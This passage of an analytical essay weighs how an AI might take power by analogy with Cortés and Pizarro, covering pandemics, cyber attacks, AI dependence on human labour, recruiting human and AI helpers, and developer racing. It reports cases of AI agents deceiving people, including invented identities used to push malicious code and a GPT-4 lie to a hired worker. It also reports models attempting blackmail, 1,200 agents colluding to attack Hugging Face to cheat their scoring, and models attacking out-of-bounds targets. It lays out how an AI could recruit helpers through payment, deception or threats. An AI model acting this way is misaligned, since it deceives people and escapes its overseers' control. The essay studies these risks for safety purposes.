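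Even a model well past CB-2 would not give an AI everything that smallpox gave Cortés, because the disease would also have to hurt the AI's opponents more than the people the AI relied on. Fictional AIs manage this by controlling the cure. Governments have also begun to prepare. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and the United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

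We would learn much more about this danger by repeating the 2025 trial with current models and trained scientists, again on harmless material. The new trial should include a group in which the AI plans the work and people only carry it out. If that group did no better than scientists working without AI, laboratory work would still be a serious obstacle for an AI.

### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19, the most recent large epidemic, did not leave states open to seizure by outsiders. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. That is roughly a fiftieth of the lowest death rate estimated for Mexico in 1520.

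Covid-19 disabled some organisations without killing many of their members. In March 2020 an outbreak forced the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt into port at Guam for nearly two months. More than a quarter of the roughly 4,800 crew caught the virus, and one died. It also infected leaders, including the British prime minister Boris Johnson, who spent several days in intensive care while his foreign secretary stood in for him. But most governments gained emergency powers, and people largely obeyed orders to stay at home.

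Some governments did fall during the Covid epidemic in 2020 and 2021. Soldiers seized power in Mali and Myanmar, and the Taliban took Afghanistan as American troops left. All of these groups were already armed and active in their countries, and probably none of them needed the epidemic to win.

This is good evidence that a large epidemic doesn't always make a state easy to conquer, but COVID-19 was far milder than smallpox in Mexico and it spared no rival power. When people couldn't meet, they moved much of their work, schooling and medical care onto computers, which would favour an AI. In a deadlier epidemic today, employers would have a strong reason to give sick people's work to AI systems, and might not take it back afterwards.

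### Disruption of networks and infrastructure

An attack on computer networks could stop people from working without making anyone ill. It could also cut leaders off from their officials for a few days.

AI models are now very good at finding the weaknesses that such an attack would use. In a test of 1,829 software flaws that were already public, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos may have read about some of these flaws in training, so a security firm's comparison is stronger evidence. By Anthropic's account, the firm found that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

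Finding a software flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. Mythos 5.2 managed the latter in 341 of the 869 tasks on the ExploitGym benchmark, some of which are impossible. Anthropic says the model can't yet run whole cyber operations by itself while developing new methods and adapting to the defence, so it has not reached the company's top cyber tier. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The two companies define their levels differently, so we can't tell from these ratings which model is more dangerous.

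*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra on simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked out-of-bounds targets through their software suppliers without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

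All this is still some way from disabling a country. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours. An accident cut nearly all power in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and most of it was back by the next morning. To disable a society as an epidemic did, an attack would have to keep systems down for weeks, which would probably require destroying equipment or breaking systems again as fast as people repaired them. Defenders can also use the same models. An engineer at Mozilla told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws in the Firefox browser.

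These systems therefore have weaknesses, but an attacker would still have to create a long disruption. A useful test would be to have the best current models attack realistic copies of power grids, banks and telephone networks, and measure how quickly the operators recover. Recovery within a day would suggest that such attacks would do much less to disable a society than smallpox did.

### Failure of AI systems that many organisations share

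Organisations that depend on the same supplier can all fail at once. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. That software wasn't AI, but many companies now rely on AI models supplied by a few others.

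*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents an extreme thought experiment, set in the distant future, in which the AI running a fully automated economy stops. People can't operate the factories or understand the technology, so they have to rebuild with their own labour and may fall back to a primitive state amid violent conflict. A failure of today's AI systems would be damaging, but people still know how to do most of the work.

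An accidental failure would also be of little use to the AI that failed, because it would be out of action just when people were weakest. A different AI might benefit, as might one that stopped work deliberately. The threat of stopping may matter more than an actual failure. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Smallpox weakened the Aztecs' resistance, but it didn't give them a reason to keep Cortés.

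Modern societies already depend on AI to some extent, and this dependence seems likely to grow. Companies and governments could measure it by switching off their AI systems for a day or a week and recording what stopped working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills, and tested plans for switching to the fallbacks. If hospitals and banks that had taken these precautions still couldn't cope for a week without AI, AI systems would already have considerable power over them.

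### Unemployment and the loss of shared information

Mass unemployment would leave people healthy but make them less necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could eventually become a physical danger. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need because serving machines paid better. The first sign could be a rise in the price of resource-intensive goods, well before any became unavailable. The argument is theoretical, and its simple model assumes that the share of work not yet automated falls to zero within a fixed time, so it can't be used to predict whether that will happen.

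The Great Depression is a partial test of whether mass unemployment could disable a modern society. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers had no job, and six million Germans were registered as unemployed. Americans elected a new government and kept their constitution, while in Germany the crisis helped the Nazis take power. Unemployment on this scale can destroy confidence in a political system, but the outcome depends on what else is wrong with that system. In Germany a domestic party took advantage of the crisis, and an AI would have to work through such a party or become popular itself.

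AI would have to create this condition, which would probably take years and so give governments more warning than an epidemic would. The signs to watch for are wages and employment falling together across many occupations, and states coming to draw most of their taxes from AI companies rather than workers.

The loss of shared information most closely resembles the loss of confidence that some writers see among the Aztecs. If people can't tell real recordings and orders from false ones, they may stop acting together even though nobody is ill and every machine works. This is already partly the case, since AI makes convincing fakes easy to make. We don't know whether such confusion could disable a government, which can still use couriers, face-to-face meetings and secure telephone lines. Officials could test this in exercises where they respond to a crisis while receiving many forged messages.

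### AI's dependence on human labour

AI systems can't catch a disease, but they need people to keep their machines running. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes data centres that each draw tens to hundreds of megawatts and need cooling, water and fast optical networks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that one company dominates the supply of the most capable chips and another makes them, in plants built with parts from other firms. An epidemic that killed or disabled enough of the people who run these data centres and supply their chips would disable the attacking AI as well. The Spaniards also relied on native labour, but they could grow food and have children without it.

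An AI that depended on human society for maintenance could still take control without destroying that society. Some people conclude from this dependence that AI can't wipe out humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records a speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so that if civilisation then collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. This may be right about extinction, but it is less reassuring about takeover. An AI might also misjudge how much damage it could survive.

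*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI systems' dependence on people. The AIs suffer occasional shocks, and people become less able to restore them as the human population falls. If the AIs can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them increasingly vulnerable. Repeated shocks then reduce the number of AIs relative to people, the AIs do less harm, and the human population never falls to zero.

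The model assumes that one repair fixes every copy of an AI. That is realistic for a software patch, but not for a burnt-out electrical transformer, which engineers have to replace at each site. An AI that gave up most of its sites would need far fewer repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 20,000 skilled workers to keep ten data centres and their power supply running, and that a country has a million such workers. An epidemic that killed half of them would still leave 25 times as many as the AI needs. Keeping them at work and supplied with parts while society broke down would be harder than finding enough of them.

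An AI could survive a short crisis much more easily than a long one, because chips can run for years before anyone has to replace them, though power stations need constant attention. The disaster most useful to it would be bad enough to paralyse governments but over before the spare parts ran out, which is a much narrower target than killing as many people as possible.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that trade can secure what people need only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is greater than the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 30 per cent without their work and another 10 per cent in a conflict, it does better to keep the peace. If robots reduce the first loss to 5 per cent, the total falls to 15 per cent, and the AI gains by taking everything.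 The paper compares this to *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion, the part that supplies most cells with energy, after it acquired another way to do some of the same work.

Robots would completely remove AI's dependence on people once they could run power stations, repair data centres, and build chips and more robots without human help. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems rule over people and kill them only after secretly building enough robots for an economy that doesn't need humans.

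But the danger would increase well before that point, because each job robots took over would reduce the number of people the AI needed to keep alive and willing to work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics tests and three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch. Designing a device is much easier than running the factories that make it. A clearer warning would be a large data centre, with its own power station, that ran for a year without anyone going inside. Chip factories would probably take longer to automate, but an AI with several years' supply of chips might not need to wait for them.

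## Whether people or other AI systems would side with an AI

An AI that wanted power might need workers to keep its machines running and people with money, passwords or authority. It could also seek help from other AIs. The Tlaxcalans gave Cortés thousands of warriors and a territory to retreat to, and they already had a grievance against the Aztecs. Few of the people an AI could approach today have anything similar. Most would be private individuals whose usefulness would depend on what they had access to, so one technician with the keys to a data centre might be more useful than a thousand people who run errands.

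Recruiting individuals is also slow. Tlaxcalan warriors fought alongside Cortés because their lords had allied with him, so he had to win over only a few men. An AI would have to win over ordinary people one at a time, unless it could recruit a general, a minister or the head of a large company.

### Why people might help

People might help an AI for at least six reasons, and one person could have several of them.

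| Reason for helping | What the AI has to offer | Must the helper know whom they serve? | How easily the helper can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money for each job | No | Very easily |
| Persuasion | Good arguments for a cause or an action | No | Easily, as the effect fades |
| Deception | A believable false story | No, and knowing would usually end the help | At once, on learning the truth |
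| Attachment | Company, attention and sympathy | Usually, at least that it is an AI | With difficulty, because leaving means losing the AI |
| Ideological sympathy | A cause, such as rights for AIs | Yes | Easily in practice, but belief may keep them |
| Threats | Something to fear, and proof that the AI can carry it out | No | With difficulty, but they have every reason to betray the AI |

It is safest for an AI to use helpers who don't know whom they serve, but such people will usually do only things that look innocent. People who know the truth can do much more, but the AI has to reveal itself to find out whether they are willing. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI to take power and that one in 100 would report the request. If the AI asked people at random, its chance of finding a helper before somebody reported it would be:

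0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.01) = about 1 per cent

An AI would do much better at getting people to side with it if it got to know them first, so that it could predict their answers, or if it began by asking for small favours and asked for more later.

### Agents that hire people

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can already hire people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, agents hire them for jobs such as making deliveries or taking photographs, and they receive cryptocurrency when they finish. By the next day, 130 people had applied.

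At first there was very little work. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes counted about 70 agents on a site that claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, although researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. For Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for jobs for two days and earned nothing. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports much higher demand, with more than 11,000 advertisements, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

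These numbers don't measure how much the agents decide for themselves, because a person can tell an agent to post an advertisement. The clearest example of an agent's own initiative comes from Semafor, which mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. In an earlier case, a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 paid a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. It was not acting fully independently, because a researcher operated the website on its behalf.

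JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so existing contract and labour law doesn't fit when an agent hires people. But an AI that wanted to hide could pose as an ordinary employer. The article cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its human staff without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Someone who took a job with such a company would have no reason to suspect that an AI was running it.

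An AI can therefore already hire people, at least for small and legal jobs. It is much less certain that it could hire them for something dangerous. It could split a dangerous project into errands that each look harmless, but then it would depend on many strangers to do their part, and one parcel on RentAHuman went uncollected even though 30 people applied for the job. The AI would also lose its workers if it could no longer pay them.

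### What persuasion can achieve

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

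The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with a neutral chat about something non-political. Every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

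The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they were still about 4 points behind the AI.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

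In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The participants from the charity experiment received another £1, and their earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

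This is strong evidence that AI can change opinions in a written conversation, but weak evidence that it could win allies. The Tlaxcalans stood by Cortés despite their heavy losses in the retreat from Tenochtitlan, whereas nobody in the study risked more than a pound they had just received. A helper in a takeover might have to spend months risking dismissal or prison, and the AI's influence in the study faded over a similar period.

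An AI could talk to the same person many times, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow. For loyalty, this is the most important gap in their results. The average effect may also matter less than the effect on the few people who respond most strongly, since an AI can talk to millions and concentrate on those few. On the other hand, the study's participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. A friend who noticed that somebody was doing odd favours for an AI might be more persuasive than the AI.

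### Deceiving strangers

AI agents have already tried to trick people outside a laboratory into helping them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

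In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also tried to get people or their AI coding tools to run its code by sending them messages and files directly. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment, where it could do no damage.

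AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the public does not use the models in this form. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that led the agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI is also unsure how well the agents understood that the people were real. But nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

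The maintainer's refusal is encouraging because it shows that ordinary caution can defeat a persistent agent with several false identities. But it is only one example, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Open-source maintainers also review code from strangers all the time and have learned to be suspicious, so a hotel clerk or a school secretary might be easier to fool. Attempts at deception are already happening, but we don't know how often they would succeed.

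### Attachment, sympathy and threats

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, despite another campaign, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

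The campaign delayed the model's retirement by about six months. This is relevant to a takeover because an AI that people want to shut down would benefit greatly from having defenders. But users had to do little more than complain or pay for a subscription, and OpenAI could easily give way while the model still brought in money. There is no public evidence that anyone broke the law for GPT-4o, or that the model organised the campaign. An AI that deliberately encouraged attachment and then asked for favours might get more from its users.

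Attachment could also turn into a political cause. In one of the stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, people come to see their robots as friends, and many robots argue for their own rights because somebody trained or asked them to. Some countries let AIs run for office, and human voters eventually become a minority. Campaigners for these rights don't think they are betraying anyone, so they have no reason to stop until it is too late. This is fiction, but such allies would resemble the Tlaxcalans in pursuing a goal of their own and not merely doing the AI a favour.

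A few people already sympathise with the idea of AI being in charge. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that we should prepare for AI to succeed humanity. The *Taxonomy* also mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, though wanting fewer people is different from wanting AIs to rule. Nobody is known to have helped an AI seize power against everyone else's wishes, which would go much further than approving of a distant succession. An AI would still have to win such supporters over, and it would have to tell them that it was an AI.

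The evidence on threats comes from invented situations. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Many models threatened to expose him. The experiment shows that models can attempt blackmail, but it didn't test whether a real victim would obey. Threats can quickly make people act against their own interests, but the victims stay hostile, and the AI would have to keep watching them.

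### Agents that helped one another

AI systems may be easier to recruit than people. The best evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes an incident during tests at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym hacking tasks. Some had tasks with no legitimate solution and began to look for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they found they could leave messages for each other in a system that all of them used to install software.

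Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and made rules for stopping one another's riskier plans. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to find out how the test calculated its scores so that they could cheat on it.

The attack grew much as a conqueror's coalition does. About a fifth of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them proved that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and within hours more than 90 per cent were. The attack also collapsed quickly. Early on 12 July many agents, including the leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because of something outside their control. The remaining agents did far less, partly because the attack had not produced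 the information they wanted.

METR used AI to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions to their tasks. Only 21 mentioned helping the others. Most agents seem to have joined for their own benefit, as most of Cortés's allies did.

But some agents also gave up their own chances for the group by running experiments that were likely to end their own work, and others pressured those that hesitated. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." This looks more like loyalty that requires sacrifice than anything in the persuasion study, though the agents may not have been giving up much. Those that agreed often had little time left or believed that the scoring system would fail them anyway.

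Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join because the attack was malicious. METR found only three to six that considered telling a human, and none that did so. If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, this would suggest that fewer than about one in 400 would report such an attack. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that one unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The result may therefore be closer to one decision repeated 1,200 times. Some of the agents also thought they had no way to contact anyone.

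The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI models that often made mistakes for much of the reading. They didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and feared it might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. This may well be right, since the agents showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. But it is only partly reassuring, because if agents will join almost anything that helps with their tasks, a misaligned AI could recruit them by offering that help, even if they didn't share or know its goals.

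AISI saw a smaller example in its own tests. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and giving instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these.

### Whether rival AIs would combine

These incidents don't show whether AIs from competing companies would help one another. METR noticed that the agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack necessary context, and suggested this was because they were copies of the same model or of similar ones. Models from different companies might find it harder to understand or trust each other.

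Kokotajlo expects rival AIs to reach agreements with one another. He points out that the European powers fought one another constantly, yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. In his example, a Native American who expected treaties and the balance of power in Europe to keep his people safe would have been badly wrong. Similarly, we might build AIs with different designs and owners and tell them to compete, yet find that they had agreed on a settlement that left us out.

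The comparison is a good warning, but it leaves out the states for which this strategy worked. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, although it had to give up territory. Ethiopia bought weapons from several European countries and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. Both had a government and an army that made them worth dealing with. People would start from a far stronger position than either state, because they own the chips and power stations that every AI needs. They would lose this advantage if they handed over control of the chips and power stations.

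In an online debate about such alliances, one critic asked why AIs would conspire with each other when any one of them could make a deal with people and expose the rest. The critic thought people had an advantage in making deals because they can use courts and sign contracts they intend to keep. AIs planning to seize power illegally have less reason to believe each other's promises, and revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win.

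The other side replied that people probably wouldn't offer an AI a large share of the world's future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. They also argued that the AIs might not need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some power afterwards, and that once AIs became much more capable than people, we might be unable to judge which of them was telling the truth about the others.

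The critic answered that a few people with money could make a useful offer, since an AI with modest wants might be satisfied with much less than a share of the stars. Some evidence would also be easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of a company. But the critic conceded that very capable AIs would eventually get good at making deals, while people might fail to make offers that were in their own interest. A few individuals would also struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's support.

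The critic's case seems stronger for the near future. While people can still switch AIs off and check an informer's claims, an AI that reports a conspiracy can expect a reward that people are able to deliver. Kokotajlo's case becomes stronger as AIs take over checking other AIs. The July incident somewhat supports his case, because it shows that AIs can organise themselves quickly once they find a way to communicate. But it provides little evidence about betrayal, since nobody had offered those agents anything for speaking up.

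### What would settle the question

Some of these helpers exist now, while an AI would still have to win others:

| Possible helper | Present or created | What would tell us more |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | Present for small, legal jobs | Whether people stay for months with a business that an AI runs, and whether they question strange jobs |
| Deceived strangers | Attempts present, success rate unknown | Fake requests to staff at organisations that have agreed to a test, with a count of who complies and who reports them |
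| Attached users | Present, but only for cheap and legal help | Whether anyone steals or hides a popular model when its company withdraws it |
| Ideological supporters | Opinions present, active help created | Whether a group shelters an escaped AI after learning what it is |
| People under threat | Created | A confirmed case in which a real victim obeys an AI |
| Copies of the same AI, or models from one company | Present | The July test again, with an easy way for agents to contact a human |
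| AIs from rival companies | Unknown | A test that mixes their models |

The last test would be the most useful, and companies could run it now on a sealed network. Researchers would give groups of agents tasks that they could complete only by breaking the rules together, and a way to report one another. Some groups would be copies of one model, and others would mix models from rival companies. The researchers would also vary the reward for reporting, for example by giving the informer more time to finish its own task. If cooperation broke down much more often in mixed groups than in groups of copies, it would be safer to have one company's AI check another's work. If mixed groups kept cooperating just as often, even when reporting was rewarded, Kokotajlo's prediction would look much more likely.

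A good result would be harder to trust than a bad one, since an agent might report the others only because it suspected a test. The researchers would have to make the situation convincing. They would also have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because later models may be able to make reliable deals with rivals even if current ones can't.

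## Whether AI companies and governments are too divided to respond

The people who would have to stop an AI takeover are rivals too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that train the most capable models already compete for customers and staff, and the United States and China each want to stay ahead of the other. Division can have three effects, which don't all help an attacker in the same way.

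A company that fears losing its lead may cut short its safety tests, or train a new model before it can control the last one. Either choice makes a misaligned AI more likely.

A company that catches its AI copying itself to outside computers might keep the incident secret, because the news would embarrass the company and reveal to competitors what it was working on. Other companies would then have less reason to look for the same behaviour in their own systems.

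A company or government may turn to the AI for help against a rival. Only this kind of division closely resembles the one in Peru, where Huáscar's defeated supporters joined the Spaniards against Atahualpa's generals.

For an AI to benefit from divisions among its opponents as Pizarro did, some company, party or government would have to expect defeat without the AI and believe that the AI could change the result. It would also have to think it could control the AI afterwards, or care so much about winning that it didn't mind losing control. Such rivalries already exist, and current models can give real help with hacking and research. But there is no public case of anyone knowingly using a misaligned AI to beat a rival, so this condition is only partly met.

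### Why companies might race at a loss

Risk-taking is the easiest of these effects to model, because economists can write down what each company stands to gain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. The model also varies the number of companies and the resources each has.

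More competitors make AGI more dangerous in this model. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, describes this as a collective-action problem. All the companies might prefer a slower, safer race, but each finds it hard to slow down alone.

Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that five equally matched companies are racing, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and that a catastrophe costs every company 200, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, the winner can expect:

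0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

A company without rivals would refuse this bet. But a company that drops out of the race still suffers any catastrophe the others cause, so it can expect −80. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of the prize:

0.6 × 100 ÷ 5 − 0.4 × 200 = −68

The company is therefore better off racing, but this depends on how much safer the race becomes when one company leaves. If its departure cut the risk to 30 per cent, its expected payoff from dropping out would be −60, and it would be better off leaving.

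Other models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it can't, because the catastrophe would hurt every player and so cancels out when each decides how fast to go. That holds in the example if leaving the race never changes the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face disaster only when the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. These firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The results probably differ because the leader in this model can make everyone safer by slowing down.

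In the economists' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical market size it also makes AGI safer when it arrives. Restricting access to chips, a common proposal for slowing AI down, could therefore backfire if there are only a few developers. The model gives more support to companies convincingly committing to caution, and to a cautious public project that competes with them.

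The effect of extra competitors is less certain than this model implies, because one of its authors had earlier reached the opposite result. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each player choose how tightly to restrict its technology, and the loosest choice sets the risk for everybody. The more rivals a player has, the less likely it is that a slight loosening will decide who wins. When the prize is small compared with the cost of a catastrophe, the temptation to loosen is roughly proportional to:

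(N − 1) ÷ N²

Here N is the number of players. The result is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, so two rivals are the worst case. If this model is more accurate, we should worry more about the contest between the United States and China than about another company joining the industry. In both models, though, competition is more dangerous than having a single developer.

### Developers who want to race

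In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says that many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so he rejects the idea that everybody would like to slow down and can't. He thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left, because the others would take over the money and much of the talent. He also thinks Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it alone pulled out.

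Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. His view of the race also justifies Anthropic's decision to take part in it. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show he is wrong.

Polborn's earlier model partly supports him. In it, the player who most wants to win determines how much risk everyone takes, however cautious the others are. A careful company that holds back only reduces its own chance of winning, but it would still benefit from a rule that bound everyone. Karnofsky likewise says that getting the risk really low would require everyone to follow the same rules, with government policy playing an important part.

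His disagreement with the economists is therefore mainly about voluntary agreements. If all developers wanted to slow down, each might need only a reliable promise that the others would too. If some want to race, a government has to force them to slow down. Voters might support that. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

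There may also be some chance of persuading governments not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself, because it takes on more risk for a prize that may be smaller than it expects, and makes its opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some of those who now want to race have misjudged their own interests.

### How much one company could achieve alone

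In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare one company's restraint with a common rule. In its example, three companies go from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable.

| What the companies do | Computing spent on more capable AI | Chance of catastrophe |
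|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down as far as the common rule would require | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The period lasts 18 months if all three race and 69 months under the common rule. The difference comes from what each company demands in return for a delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers this hazard by at least:

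N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the loss from waiting a month, which Gan sets at 0.0025. κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π (0.5) is the prize's share of everything the companies could gain. With three companies, the threshold is about 0.083. Under a common rule it is only 0.0025, because no company gains or loses position relative to the others, and the companies take into account all the danger they create together.

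Gan assumes the speed of the race rather than predicting it, choosing the value of κ that makes racing companies spend half their computing on research. The 75 per cent risk from racing comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

One company's restraint alone achieves about 27 per cent of what the rule would, a comparison that is more useful than the totals. Karnofsky would presumably expect a smaller share, since Gan assumes that every company takes the danger into account.

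### The dispute over pacing

The lead in AI has changed hands, and companies respond quickly when they lose it. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on several important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved resources away from other products to catch up.

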